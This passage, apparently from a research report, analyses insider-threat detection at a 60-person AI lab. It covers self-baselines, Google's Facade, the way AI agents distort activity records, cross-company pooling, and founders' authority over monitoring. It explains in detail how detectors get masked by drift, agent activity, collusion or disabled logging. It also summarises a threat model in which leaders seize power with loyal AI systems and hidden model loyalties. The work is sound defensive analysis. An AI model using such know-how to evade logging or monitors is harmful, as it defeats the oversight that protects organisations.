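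Shechter and Patil (2025), in *Microsoft Sentinel's AI-driven UEBA ushers in the next era of behavioral analytics*, explain that Sentinel feeds the results of these checks into a model that also considers what is common in the organization, so it doesn't treat every new act as suspicious. A first sign-in from an unusual place raises an anomaly at a company with tight controls, but not at one whose vendors work all over the world. This helps employees whose new behavior resembles someone else's, but it does less for a founder who is the only person at the lab to visit investors abroad.

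### An incident review, day by day

Suppose something goes wrong in a training run, and the chief scientist spends several weeks reviewing it, opening about 90 documents a day. On the first day the score is (90 − 40) / 10 = 5, which is above the lab's threshold of four, so an alert goes out. A reviewer asks about it and gets a good answer.

The next table shows the score as the review continues, assuming a window of 30 working days and daily counts that vary around 90 as much as they used to vary around 40.

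| Days of the review already in the window | Average | Standard deviation | Score for a day with 90 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 48.3 | 21.1 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 65 | 26.9 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

After a full window of 90 documents a day, 90 is normal. The alerts stop much sooner, on the second day, because a single day of 90 widens the standard deviation enough to bring the next one under the threshold. This is masking again, this time caused by the person's own recent days. When the review ends and the chief scientist goes back to 40 documents, the score is −5, which triggers an alert if the software also flags unusually low counts.

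A longer window changes little. With these numbers, the alerts stop once about 2% of the window is at the new level, so the 90-day window in Splunk's tutorial would produce two alerts and a six-month window would produce three. The median-based score that Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend adjusts more slowly. With their cutoff of 3.5 and the 30-day window, it would raise alerts for about six days. That gives reviewers more chances to notice theft, but here it would cause six interruptions about the same honest review.

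One alert may be enough if somebody reads it and records the answer. But if the lab is over its alert budget that day, the software will not repeat the alert.

### Detectors built from personal histories

An average and a standard deviation are a poor description of someone whose ordinary days fall into several kinds. Suppose the chief scientist spends a third of working days in meetings and opens no outside documents on those days, but opens 60 on every other working day. The average is 40 a day, but no day on record is close to that.

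Bertrand, Desharnais and Tawbi (2022), in *Unsupervised User-Based Insider Threat Detection Using Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models*, dealt with this by training a separate model for each of the 1,000 simulated employees in the CERT data. Their software lists each day's events by type, in order, such as a login, an email or a file opening, and converts the list into numbers. It then groups the person's days into clusters, each with its own bell curve, and works out how many clusters that person needs.

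A day's score is the logarithm of its likelihood under the person's own clusters, and dividing that score by the person's average gives a ratio. Suppose a researcher's days average −20 and the chief scientist's average −60, because the chief scientist's work is harder to predict. A day that scores −60 has a ratio of 3 for the researcher, which is high, but a ratio of 1 for the chief scientist, which is ordinary. Dividing by the average removes the fixed penalty for having an unusual job.

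The detector caught 88% of the days with misuse and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the others. Models with one cluster for everybody caught 78% and flagged 9%, so allowing for several kinds of day clearly helped. In one run, the detector caught 863 days of misuse and raised 22,960 false alarms, or about 27 for each day of misuse it caught. That would be a heavy load at a large company. At the example lab, a 6.9% rate means about four false alarms a day among 60 people, well within the budget of 20.

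The method may work less well in practice than these figures suggest, though. Bertrand and colleagues trained each model on all 502 days and then scored the same days, whereas a working detector has only past data. They also recorded only the type and order of events, so the method can't distinguish activity on 40 salary files from the same activity on 40 research notes.

More recent work adds measures of a person's history to larger neural networks. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MV-Gate*, calculate two such measures for every event. One counts how many past windows lack the action. With windows of one, three and seven days, something the person last did five days ago is missing from the first two, so it scores 2. The other measures change in frequency:

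change = (recent rate − long-run rate) / long-run rate

If a person has done something three times in the last three days and ten times in the last 30, the recent rate is 1 a day and the long-run rate is 0.33, so the relative change is 2, meaning the action is three times as frequent as usual. A network trained on labeled examples of misuse then uses both measures to decide which events deserve more attention.

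On one version of the CERT data, MV-Gate caught 92.7% of the misuse, and 98.5% of its alerts were correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.951, and 0.957 on a second version. Without the two history measures, it caught 80.5%. This is good evidence that changes in a person's habits provide information that the events alone do not.

MV-Gate is weaker evidence for a person with no peers, because it learns from other people's misuse which changes matter, and a lab of 60 will have few or no confirmed cases to train it on. An infrastructure lead who restores a backup every two months would also get the highest possible novelty score each time, since all three windows in the example are shorter than two months.

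A detector described as "user-based" does not necessarily compare people with their own past. In *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025) arrange each simulated employee's sessions in order, but they train a single network on everyone's honest records. The network reconstructs a person's record, and a large error counts as a sign of misuse. A chief scientist could score badly because the network learned mostly from people with other jobs.

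In Elbasheer and Akinfaderin's main test, where nearly half the users were malicious, the network caught 173 of 174 malicious users and wrongly flagged 12 of 210 honest ones. In another test, with five malicious users and 120 honest ones, it caught all five but also flagged ten honest users, so two-thirds of its alerts were false. They say the method still needs validation on real data.

### When the past is a poor guide

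Comparing people with their own past can only reveal change, so misuse that began on someone's first day looks normal. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin avoided this by training only on honest records. Bertrand and colleagues trained on all the records, as a real company would have to, and warn that if a model has too many clusters, days of misuse can form their own cluster and look ordinary. Only 966 of about 330,000 days in the simulated data included misuse, but if a person misused access every Friday, a fifth of the workdays in their own record would involve misuse.

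New employees have no past at the company either, but a monitoring system can compare them with their colleagues instead. Sentinel also marks accounts less than 30 days old, so a reviewer can discount their first-time alerts.

A founder has no comparable colleagues and no ordinary period of their own to use as a baseline. The record starts with the company, when the founder already had full access and was hiring, raising money and setting up the office at once. Discovery Loop was only a few months old in December 2026, too young to fill a 180-day window. Waiting does not solve this, because the founder's work keeps changing. If the founder raises money again 18 months later, no window in Sentinel's list will reach back to the first round, so sending confidential documents to outside investors will again look new.

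The lab could keep the records of the first fundraising round and compare the second with them. That would make more sense than comparing a fundraising week with a quiet one, but a single earlier round, like a single peer, gives no standard deviation. A reviewer could still check whether the documents went to the same kinds of recipient in both rounds.

Researchers' work also changes, usually with each project. Suppose the example lab's 30 researchers work in eight teams and every project lasts three months. Each researcher starts four projects a year, so if the first day on a project raises an alert, the researchers will trigger about 120 alerts a year. That is less than one per working day, which a small lab can handle. People with broad jobs do new things more often, even when compared only with their own past. The chief scientist follows all eight teams and so sees 32 new projects a year,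 eight times as many as any researcher.

Such changes can come from the company itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Compared only with their own past, each researcher might seem to have changed habits suddenly and without explanation, but a comparison with peers would show that everyone had moved at once.

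Ciocarlie and colleagues note that each person's normal behavior shifts, so analysts who understand the organization have to keep adjusting the models. They add that a model trained on one company's staff rarely transfers to another. At a small lab, the analyst may be the infrastructure lead, whose own behavior is some of the hardest to model.

A gradual change is harder to detect than a sudden one, such as the start of a new project. If a person's activity rises slowly, the baseline rises with it, and each day resembles the days before. The reason is often legitimate, for example when a lab grows and its chief scientist has more to read. A company can keep a second, fixed baseline from an earlier period and review the difference a few times a year. But at a lab that has tripled in size, that comparison will flag nearly everyone, and a reviewer will again have to find out which changes are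 due to the work.

### Agents and the volume of activity

Software that does part of a person's job can change the record of their activity faster than any promotion or project. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, opening files and running commands on someone's behalf, and Anthropic's staff use Claude in this way. In October 2026, the company reported in the filing for its stock-market listing that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company also reported in the filing that the value of its internal Claude use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. That is about a doubling every month, though part of the growth reflects a growing staff.

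The amount of code written does not show how many log events it produced, because an agent can write a great deal after opening one file. The filing also does not define a "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. The number of files that agents open may therefore have grown much less than 45-fold, or much more.

OpenAI's figures show how quickly a researcher's recent past can go out of date. OpenAI values each researcher's use of agents at the prices customers pay. Tunguz (2026), an investor who analyzed OpenAI's data, put the median researcher's use at $14 a day in late March, and OpenAI put it at more than $600 by mid-August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reported $2,400 for October, 62% more than in September. A six-month window ending in October would start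 soon after the median was $14 a day.

If a researcher's use kept growing by 62% a month, an ordinary day would be about three times the researcher's average over the previous six months. That day would score only about 2.6, because steady growth also widens the standard deviation. A threshold of four would raise no alert, while one of 2.5 would raise an alert every day. A ten-day window would track the growth better but would produce the false novelty described earlier.

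Agents also make colleagues less alike. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives September figures for daily use of $1,500 at the median and $11,000 at the 90th percentile. In October, the 90th percentile reached $23,000, and its ratio to the median rose from about seven to nearly ten. A researcher who once had 29 good peers may therefore have fewer.

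The change extends beyond research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median output of text and code from the company's AI tools rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold among legal staff between November 2025 and June 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) cautions that OpenAI is not a typical employer, since its staff know the tools well and can use them without limits. A 60-person AI lab is probably more like OpenAI than like an insurance company.

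A personal baseline becomes less sensitive once it adjusts to a jump in activity and the alerts stop. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. Suppose a researcher at the example lab starts doing the same, and the daily count of outside documents goes from 5 to 45. The first day scores (45 − 5) / 3, or 13.3, and somebody asks about it. A month later, the average is 45 and the standard deviation is, say, 12. If the researcher then opens 20 extra documents by hand to copy them, the score is 1.7, compared with 6.7 before the agents arrived.

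### Telling people from their agents

This damage depends on the agents' activity appearing under the researcher's name. Many companies cannot say whether it does. In a survey that the security vendor Aembit commissioned, 68% of organizations could not clearly distinguish what people did from what AI agents did, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Aembit sells access controls for software and has an interest in the problem, but the detailed answers make the figure believable. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* lists them, and many organizations use several arrangements at once:

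| How the organization identifies an agent in its systems | Share of organizations | Effect on a self-baseline |
|---|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% | The activity belongs to a program, and the person behind it may not appear |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% | Nobody can tell from the account whose agent acted |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% | The lab can score the agent separately if it records who started it |
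| A human user's identity | 31% | The agent's activity becomes part of the person's past |
| Not sure | 12% | Unknown |

Moving agents off people's accounts makes the human record meaningful again, but it creates a blind spot if nobody watches the agents' accounts. Google's Facade, for instance, does not score non-human accounts. Sentinel now covers sign-ins by such accounts, as Shechter and Patil describe, so a program that runs the same job every night can have a self-baseline, probably a better one than any human's. But an agent that a researcher started this morning for a single task has no past to compare against.

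A lab can link agents to the people using them if it plans for this. OpenAI counts the agents each researcher runs, including those that the researcher's own agents started, so it can trace at least some activity back through several steps. A security log would also need to show which files each agent opened and what the person had asked it to do. The instruction matters because an agent asked to fix one bug may open 300 files that its user never mentioned, and that number reveals very little about the user.

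## Partial peers: scoring an action against the person's context

A self-baseline can show that the chief scientist's behavior has changed, but not whether the change fits the job. Coworkers' records can help with that even if no coworker does similar work. Suppose the chief scientist opens the plan for a new training run, and the only people who have used it so far are four researchers whose weekly meeting the chief scientist attends. Software can find that connection, which makes the access unsurprising.

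Scoring an action against the person's context is the best technical answer for users who have no peers. The people connected with a user are partial peers, who share part of the user's working life but not the whole job. The software scores one action at a time by comparing these partial peers to the people connected with the file.

*Detecting Inappropriate Access to Electronic Health Records Using Collaborative Filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) took the technique that shops use to recommend products and applied it to hospital records. *Cadence* (Amin, Garg and Coskun, 2019) estimated how probable an event is in a given context by training software to tell real events from random ones. Google's Facade uses both ideas, and Kantchelian and colleagues presented its design at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

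### How Facade describes a person and a file

In Facade, a person's context is a set of facts about their job, which the software refreshes every day. Two of the facts are broad labels, the type of job and roughly how long the person has worked at Google. The rest are four lists of coworkers, each with weights:

| List | Who is on it | Who counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | People who attend the same meetings, except private or confidential ones | Those who share many meetings, especially small ones |
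| Code reviews | People who check the person's code or whose code the person checks | Those with frequent and recent reviews |
| Management | People with the same manager or the same manager's manager | Those with the same manager, who count double |
| Cost center | People in the same budget unit | Nobody, since all have equal weight |

If each shared meeting counts as one divided by its number of participants, a four-person meeting counts 15 times as much as a 60-person one. The infrastructure lead's on-call partners would therefore stand out from people who share only the all-staff meeting with the lead.

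Facade describes a file by a weighted list of the people who have opened it. If the chief scientist has opened a plan six times, a researcher three times and an engineer once, the list contains their usernames with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The list changes with every access, so the method works for files created after Google trained the software. Facade describes data tables and internal websites in the same way. It ignores what a person did with the resource, so it treats viewing a document the same as sharing it.

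The person's own username is not part of the context. When someone changes teams, the new coworkers replace the old ones on the lists, and Google does not have to retrain anything.

### Learning from mismatched pairs

Neural networks turn each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a direction in space. There is one network for people and one for each type of resource. The score for an access is the cosine distance between the person's embedding and the resource's. Here it runs from 0, when the embeddings point the same way, to 1, when they are at right angles.

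Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with the chief scientist's context at (0.8, 0.6) and a training plan at (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and subtracting that from 1 gives a distance of 0.04. For a payroll table at (0, 1), the sum is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4, so opening the table would be scored as ten times as unusual as opening the plan.

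Companies have too few confirmed cases of misuse to teach the networks where to place people and files, so Facade makes up strange events. If the log shows a researcher opening a training plan and an accountant opening an invoice, the software pairs the researcher with the invoice and the accountant with the plan. It creates ten mismatched pairs for each real one, and the networks learn to give real pairs low scores and mismatched pairs high ones.

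This can go wrong if the descriptions reveal which pairs are real. For example, if both halves of a pair contained the username of the person who acted, the networks could identify real pairs by matching the names. They would then rate every access that actually happened as normal, including theft. To catch this kind of error, Kantchelian and colleagues hide a random half of the people and resources during training and check the scores on events that involve them.

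### Lift

Lift is how much more likely an action is in a given context than it is overall:

lift = P(a,c) / (P(a) × P(c))

P(a,c) is the share of all events in which someone with context c takes action a. P(a) is the share with action a, whoever takes it, and P(c) is the share with context c, whatever the action. A lift of 1 means the pair occurs as often as it would if action and context were independent.

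Training on mismatched pairs leads to this formula. Real pairs occur with frequency P(a,c), and mismatched pairs occur with frequency P(a) × P(c) because the software draws the two halves independently. The best way to tell them apart is to score each pair by the ratio of those frequencies. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, with a suitable training objective, the ideal model ranks events exactly by lift, treating those with the lowest lift as most suspicious.

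Suppose the example lab has a log of 100,000 file openings. The 30 researchers account for 50,000 of them and the chief scientist for 2,000.

| File type | All openings | By researchers | Researchers' lift | By the chief scientist | Chief scientist's lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reports | 10,000 | 8,000 | 1.6 | 600 | 3.0 |
| Board papers | 200 | 2 | 0.02 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Salary files | 400 | 4 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.125 |

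When the chief scientist opens board papers, P(a,c) is 0.00016, P(a) is 0.002 and P(c) is 0.02, so the lift is 0.00016 / 0.00004 = 4. This is the least suspicious event in the table, even though board papers are the rarest files in it. A researcher opening the same papers has a lift of 0.02 and ranks near the top of the list.

A score based only on how often the chief scientist opens each kind of file would work less well. Board papers make up 0.8% of the chief scientist's file openings and training reports 30%, so opening a board paper would look suspicious just because the lab has few of them.

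The formula can also be written as P(c|a) / P(c), which is the context's share of the action's events divided by its share of all events. If the chief scientist worked half as much and opened half as many board papers, both shares would roughly halve and the lift would stay at about 4. This is why Kantchelian and colleagues claim that people with uncommon contexts "are not unfairly highlighted by the model". These people get a high score only if they do something unexpected for their context.

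The claim is correct for the true probabilities, and the method improves on the peer score, which penalizes the chief scientist every day for not being a researcher. But the probability that a person in that context takes each action still has to be estimated. If only one person has the context, the estimate relies on that person's own past actions, and the counts can be very small. Suppose a file has been opened ten times in the whole log, and we would expect 0.2 of those openings to be the chief scientist's by chance. If the chief scientist has never opened it, the measured lift is 0, the most suspicious value possible. If they have opened it once, the lift is 5.

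Facade's networks evaluate a rare context by its resemblance to others, using the usernames they share, rather than by raw counts. The proof does not cover this step, because it treats contexts as having no resemblance to one another and assumes that the model has learned them perfectly. How fairly Facade scores a user without peers therefore depends on how good the resemblance is.

### What the test at Google found

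The 15 volunteers who played attackers at Google produced 980 events that investigators could trace. Each volunteer looked for sensitive information about one of four subjects: a media-sharing platform, a hardware product, AI research or security research. Most were software engineers with plenty of similar colleagues, so the test provides little evidence about people who have none.

Facade's best single result was an access that it ranked among the most suspicious three in a million, which is the 0.0003% false positive rate that Google reports. An analyst examining the top 1 in 100,000 events would have found four from the exercise, all about the hardware product. Examining the top 1 in 10,000 would have found events from three of the four subjects, but at Google's volume that is about 2,700 events a day, which Kantchelian and colleagues consider too many to review.

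Google's daily ranking of people avoids this. To score someone's past week, the software groups similar actions into clusters and adds up the highest score from each cluster. If a researcher opens 50 hardware drawings that score up to 0.9 and one salary file that scores 0.7, the total is 1.6. Adding all 51 scores would put the busiest people at the top of the list. Google's method found three or four of the 15 volunteers with ten reviews a day. Simpler ways of combining the scores needed at least ten times as many reviews to find the same number.

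The headline false positive rate of under 0.01% also comes from those ten reviews a day. Because nearly everyone in the company is innocent, Kantchelian and colleagues treat the share of people whom analysts review as the false positive rate. At the example lab, a rate of 0.01% would allow one review every 167 working days. If the lab reviewed one person a day, its rate would be about 1.7% with the same software.

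In a second step, Facade drops an event, however strange it looks, if coworkers with similar contexts do similar things at about the same time, on the assumption that they share a business reason. One such coworker was enough in the version that Kantchelian and colleagues tuned. They argue that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one, which is also the reasoning behind rules that require two people to approve a sensitive action. The filter made no difference for documents, but it reduced the number of internal web requests that analysts had to examine to find an attack by a factor of more than 20.

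Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade also exposed several malicious events that nobody had suspected within weeks of its deployment, though they give no count. They also check that certain categories of employee do not appear too often among the people it flags, but they do not list the categories, so it is unclear whether senior staff are included.

### How much imperfect data Facade tolerates

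Real logs contain errors and past misconduct, and companies reorganize. Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade against each of these:

- **Age.** A model a year old did about as well as a new one in the range where reviewers work, despite a year of transfers and canceled projects.
- **Mismatched pairs that are ordinary.** Swapping files between two accountants produces an event that could easily happen. Detection did not suffer when up to 5% of the mismatched pairs were really ordinary events, and it may have improved.
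- **Events under the wrong name.** Facade still found some attack events at 1 in 100,000 when fewer than 1% of the "normal" events were random pairs. Accuracy fell as the share grew.
- **Past misuse in the training data.** Facade still worked when the records it learned from already contained the volunteers' attack events, up to a point. With 256 copies of them, it did worse than chance.

The last result is less reassuring for a small company, because even 256 copies made up only about 0.0025% of Google's training events. At the example lab, one person is nearly 2% of the staff, so years of misuse by that person could easily make up a larger share of the record than any Google tested.

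### Facade at a lab of 60

Google has published Facade results only for its own workforce, so we have to infer from Facade's design how it would perform at the example lab.

Partial peers would probably work well for the chief scientist. The meeting list would contain all 30 researchers, who are also the main users of the research files, so the chief scientist's 40 outside documents a day would look ordinary and the daily false alarm would disappear. The full peer group failed because it used a researcher's reading volume as the norm for the chief scientist, and partial peers remove that comparison.

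The same connections would hide misuse. Facade has a blind spot for misuse within a person's own work, which is one or two projects for an ordinary researcher but nearly all the lab's research for the chief scientist. If the chief scientist copied 4,000 research documents for a competitor, each would look like something a chief scientist might read, and the clusters would keep their number from adding much to the total. A self-baseline, which gave that day a score of 396, would catch the theft at once, so the lab would need both methods.

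Mismatched pairs would also be a problem. For a researcher in a team of four, only 3 of the other 59 people are teammates, so about 5% of the mismatched pairs would be ordinary events. For the chief scientist, the share would be at least half because of the 30 researchers alone, assuming that everyone opens a similar number of files. Google's encouraging result covers only shares up to 5%.

The founder would be harder to describe. A chief executive has no manager, so the management list would be empty, as would the code-review list unless the founder still writes code. Investors and outside lawyers do not have accounts at the lab, and Facade ignores private meetings, which for a founder might include most conversations about fundraising, hiring and acquisitions. That would leave almost nothing except the all-staff and leadership meetings.

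Suppose the founder is secretly negotiating to buy a small company and opens a technical assessment that one engineer wrote. They have met about it four times, always privately. Google excludes private meetings from Facade's data to protect employees' privacy, so the founder would appear to have little connection with the file's only user, and Facade would give the access a high score. The lab could include private meetings, but the same privacy concern applies at a small lab. A reviewer could ask the founder about the access, though the answer might be confidential.

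Facade also drops the first access to any resource, because the resource has no earlier users to compare with. This is acceptable at Google, since most files that matter there have many users. At the lab, the infrastructure lead is often the first person to use a new storage system, and the founder is often the first to open a contract. If nobody else ever opens the contract, any later comparison is only with the founder's own past accesses, which makes it a self-baseline.

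Two of Google's settings would work poorly in a 60-person lab. The cutoff for discarding widely used resources is 2,000 people a day, which is at most 2% of Google's workforce. Two percent of the lab is 1.2 people, so it would discard every file that two people opened on the same day. The filter for shared events works only when someone else has a similar context, so it would remove many of the researchers' false alarms but few of the founder's. A larger share of the remaining alarms would then be about the founder. The filter also assumes that people rarely do wrong together, which is a weaker assumption where leaders could collude.

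Ranking people by weekly total may bring back some of the unfairness that lift removes. Lift applies to single events, but the total adds up scores across clusters, so a person whose work covers many subjects has more chances to add to it. Facade reduces this effect by ignoring events below a minimum score. But if the chief scientist had one borderline event of 0.5 in each of four projects, the total would be 2.0, higher than that of a researcher with a single access that scored 0.9.

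Finally, the lab would have little data to train the networks on. Google's ten billion training events come to at most 100,000 per person. At that rate, the lab would collect 6 million a year. Having only 60 contexts is a bigger problem, because the networks could probably memorize which files go with each person instead of learning how coworkers' files relate. Their scores would then mainly reflect each person's past.

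### Borrowing peers from other companies

A lab can also look for partial peers at other labs. Each AI lab has a chief scientist, so if the 29 labs that researchers and investors founded in two years shared their records, each chief scientist would have 28 others for comparison. The shared records would also provide the role average that partial pooling lacked.

Suppose the chief scientists in the pool open an average of 40 outside documents a day, with a standard deviation of 30. The theft of 4,000 documents would score 132. The pool is more useful for assessing a chief scientist who has opened 300 a day since joining, which would score 8.7. A self-baseline would treat that rate as normal, and no colleague could provide a comparison.

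The closest existing service is Microsoft's external benchmarks for its Copilot assistant, which show customers how widely companies of similar size or industry normally use the software, according to Microsoft (2024). ITPro's *This new Microsoft tool lets enterprises track internal AI adoption rates* reports that comparisons among people with similar jobs stay within one company. Sentinel likewise builds its baselines and peer groups from the customer's own data, according to Microsoft.

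Companies do share other information about insiders. Members of Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, record people they suspect of dishonesty, and other members can check job applicants and staff against the list, according to Cifas' *Insider Threat Database*. The list pools cases of suspected misconduct and has no record of what honest work looks like. In finance, SIFMA's *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2024) collects advice and survey results from the trade association's member firms. About 90% of responding firms' programs, for example, also cover accidental harm.

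#### Confidentiality

Activity logs reveal a great deal about a company, and *FedAT* (Gayathri, Sajjanhar and colleagues, 2024) states that organizations never agree to share them. SIFMA warns that laws outside the United States, especially in the European Union, restrict employee monitoring more tightly and in some cases may forbid practices it recommends. *Entente* (2025), a study of network intrusion detection, points out that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may prevent even parts of a single organization from exchanging raw logs.

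Averages would not fully solve the problem for jobs with one holder, since each company would contribute one person's record. If three labs published the average for their chief scientists, any two of them could combine their own figures and work out the third's. If competitors saw a sudden rise in the number of confidential files a founder sends out, they might infer that the company is raising money.

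Federated learning is a partial answer. Each company trains a copy of a shared model on its own logs and sends only the model's updated settings to a central server, which averages them and returns the result. This cycle repeats. Gayathri and colleagues built an insider detector this way. In *Privacy-Preserving Insider Threat Detection via Federated Learning and Behavioural Feature Engineering*, Abbasi (2026) trained one across ten simulated organizations and reached 99.33% accuracy. Adding random noise to protect individuals' privacy lowered accuracy to 90.0%.

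Both studies used the CERT data rather than pooling data from real companies. Misuse is so rare there that accuracy means little. In one version, software that never raised an alert would be 99.7% accurate. Abbasi's F1 score of 94.74% without the noise is more informative, but results on this dataset are often unrealistically high. Jurišić and Tomičić reviewed 131 studies in *The Cert Dataset Decade* (2026) and found that nearly half used an easier version, with 70 insiders among 1,000 people. Fewer than a quarter used the more realistic version, which has 5 among 4,000. They conclude that the resulting performance figures do not carry over to working systems.

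The simulations also leave out the main difficulty, which is that honest employees behave differently at different organizations. Gayathri and colleagues sensibly gave their simulated sites different kinds of misuse, but every site's honest employees came from the CERT data, which simulates a single organization.

#### Comparability

Companies do not describe their work in the same terms. Facade's trained model consists largely of relationships among Google usernames, which mean nothing elsewhere and which Google keeps confidential. Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo (2025), in *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*, offered other organizations the code, but each would have to train the model from scratch on its own records. A shared model would need common labels, such as "evaluation result" or "investor document", that people at every lab applied in the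 same way.

Company size would also matter, because the standard method of federated learning gives each company influence in proportion to its data. If the example lab trained a model together with a company of 10,000, and everyone generated a similar number of records, the lab would have about 0.6% of the influence. The shared model would mostly describe the larger company's staff, and that company's only chief scientist might manage 500 researchers.

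Even similar labs may give the same title to different jobs. One chief scientist may write code all day, another may recruit and sit in on project meetings, and a third may have agents read hundreds of files overnight. Founders also differ in when they do particular kinds of work. A founder raising money in March would be the only one in the pool sending documents to investors that month, unless another lab was also raising money.

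## Founders, authority over monitoring, and checks that need no baseline

Even if every AI lab shared its records and the example lab's founder had a good peer group, the founder would still employ the people who read the alerts. That authority affects what reviewers do with a score, however accurate it is, which is a separate problem from the difficulty of interpreting a score without peers.

Lacking peers and having authority over reviewers can each occur without the other. The infrastructure lead has no peers but cannot dismiss a reviewer. At a company with ten vice presidents, each has nine possible peers but may still decide the reviewer's pay. The founder of a small lab has no peers and has authority over everyone who might review the logs. The chief scientist probably has authority over the 30 researchers, who are best placed to judge whether a chief scientist's reading makes sense.

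The infrastructure lead runs the lab's servers and so can probably switch off the logging or edit the logs. The lab can remove that technical power by sending a copy of the logs to a system that someone else administers, but it has no such easy way to remove the founder's authority.

### What authority does to a perfect score

Even if the example lab had software that flagged every improper act and nothing else, it would deal with misuse only if the lab logged the activity, a reviewer read the alert, the reviewer reported it to someone with the power to act, and that person acted. If each of these four steps works 99% of the time for a researcher, the lab deals with 96% of a researcher's misuse. If each works 80% of the time for the founder, the lab deals with 41% of the founder's misuse.

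An exemption is an instruction not to log or score a particular account. A founder can have good reasons to ask for one, such as confidential talks with investors or complaints about members of staff. The security team would also welcome one, because it would end the daily false alarms from peer comparison. But the exemption would hide anything dishonest the founder did, and anything done by someone who stole the founder's password. It is safer to drop the peer comparison and keep the logging.

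If the founder has no exemption, the alert goes to someone who works for the founder. Purview's pseudonyms would give that reviewer little protection, since the reviewer would recognize the founder as the only person at the lab who sends fundraising documents to dozens of investors. The reviewer may also sincerely accept the founder's explanation, because misuse depends on what the organization has authorized, and at a small lab the founder usually decides that. The limits on a founder come from the board, other shareholders, contracts and the law, so the people who can credibly call a founder's act misuse are mostly outside the staff.

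Leaders may also act together. If the founder, the chief scientist and the infrastructure lead all copied files in the same week, masking could hide each of them in a small-group baseline, and Facade's filter for shared events could drop some of the evidence. A reviewer also couldn't rely on one leader to confirm another's explanation.

### What Forethought recommends for leaders of AI companies

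In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat an AI company's leaders as one of the main dangers. They argue that once AI surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, a small group or even one person could use it to seize control of a country. A leader who wants to do this today needs many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or report the plan. AI workers loyal to the leader would remove that obstacle. A chief executive could also order AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, or keep the most capable model for a few people's use.

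A coup is a far more extreme case than copying documents for a competitor, but it requires some of the same access. The report warns that senior executives might have, or demand, permission to use models without safeguards, and concludes that security must hold against "even the most senior insiders". It recommends several controls on internal AI use:

- The company logs how staff use its models and reviews the patterns along with each user's role and duties.
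- Staff reach unrestricted models only through an interface that records what they do, or with permission from several people.
- For research that could be either legitimate or harmful, reviewers check the logs against the person's official duties afterward, or the model refuses to help until several people have approved. Projects that use more computing power need more approvals and a closer review.
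- If a company keeps a powerful capability to itself, it gives the logs and transcripts to several trusted parties, who could include board members, auditors, regulators and legislators.

Checking a founder's activity against their official duties reveals little, because those duties can justify opening almost anything. Sharing the logs with outsiders is more useful, because it puts the evidence in front of people the founder does not employ. It also gives more people access to confidential records, so a lab would have to choose the outsiders carefully.

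Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power, but gives reasons to adopt them anyway. A leader cannot cancel government oversight or a contract's terms alone. Other safeguards become harder to remove once colleagues value them and they barely slow work. Some leaders would also misuse power only if it were easy. This last argument applies best to a small lab. A founder who can take files unnoticed has little reason to stop and think, but one who must first switch off the logging has to do something that others may see. For example, an outside director who expects a copy of the logs every night would notice when none arrived.

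### How auditors deal with managers who can override controls

Financial auditors call this problem management override of controls and have detailed procedures for it. For example, a company may require two signatures on large payments, but a chief executive can tell the second person to sign.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that auditors use in many countries. Its *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) requires auditors to consider the possibility of management override of controls throughout the audit. The standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. It states that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by management than fraud by employees, because managers can often manipulate records or get around controls that would stop anyone else. The *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (IAASB, 2025) adds that the standard covers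 organizations of every size. According to a guide by Ciferi, an auditor may document reasons for thinking that a company's revenue figures carry no fraud risk, but can never rule out the risk of override this way.

The US regulator of company auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), takes the same approach. Its *Fraud Risk Resources* lists three procedures that auditors must carry out to address override, and its *AS 2401* explains them. The last column of the table gives suggested equivalents for an AI lab, which are not part of any standard.

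| What the auditor tests | How | Possible equivalent at the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the accounts | Selects entries and checks the documents behind them, with particular attention to late entries, round numbers and missing explanations | Select changes to permissions and logging settings, and find out who asked for each |
| Estimates | Compares last year's estimates with what actually happened, looking for bias | Compare what leaders said they would do with sensitive access with what the logs show |
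| Significant unusual transactions | Reads the paperwork, checks that someone approved the transaction under company policy, and judges whether it had a real business purpose | Ask for the purpose and approval of rare acts, such as moving a model to an outside computer |

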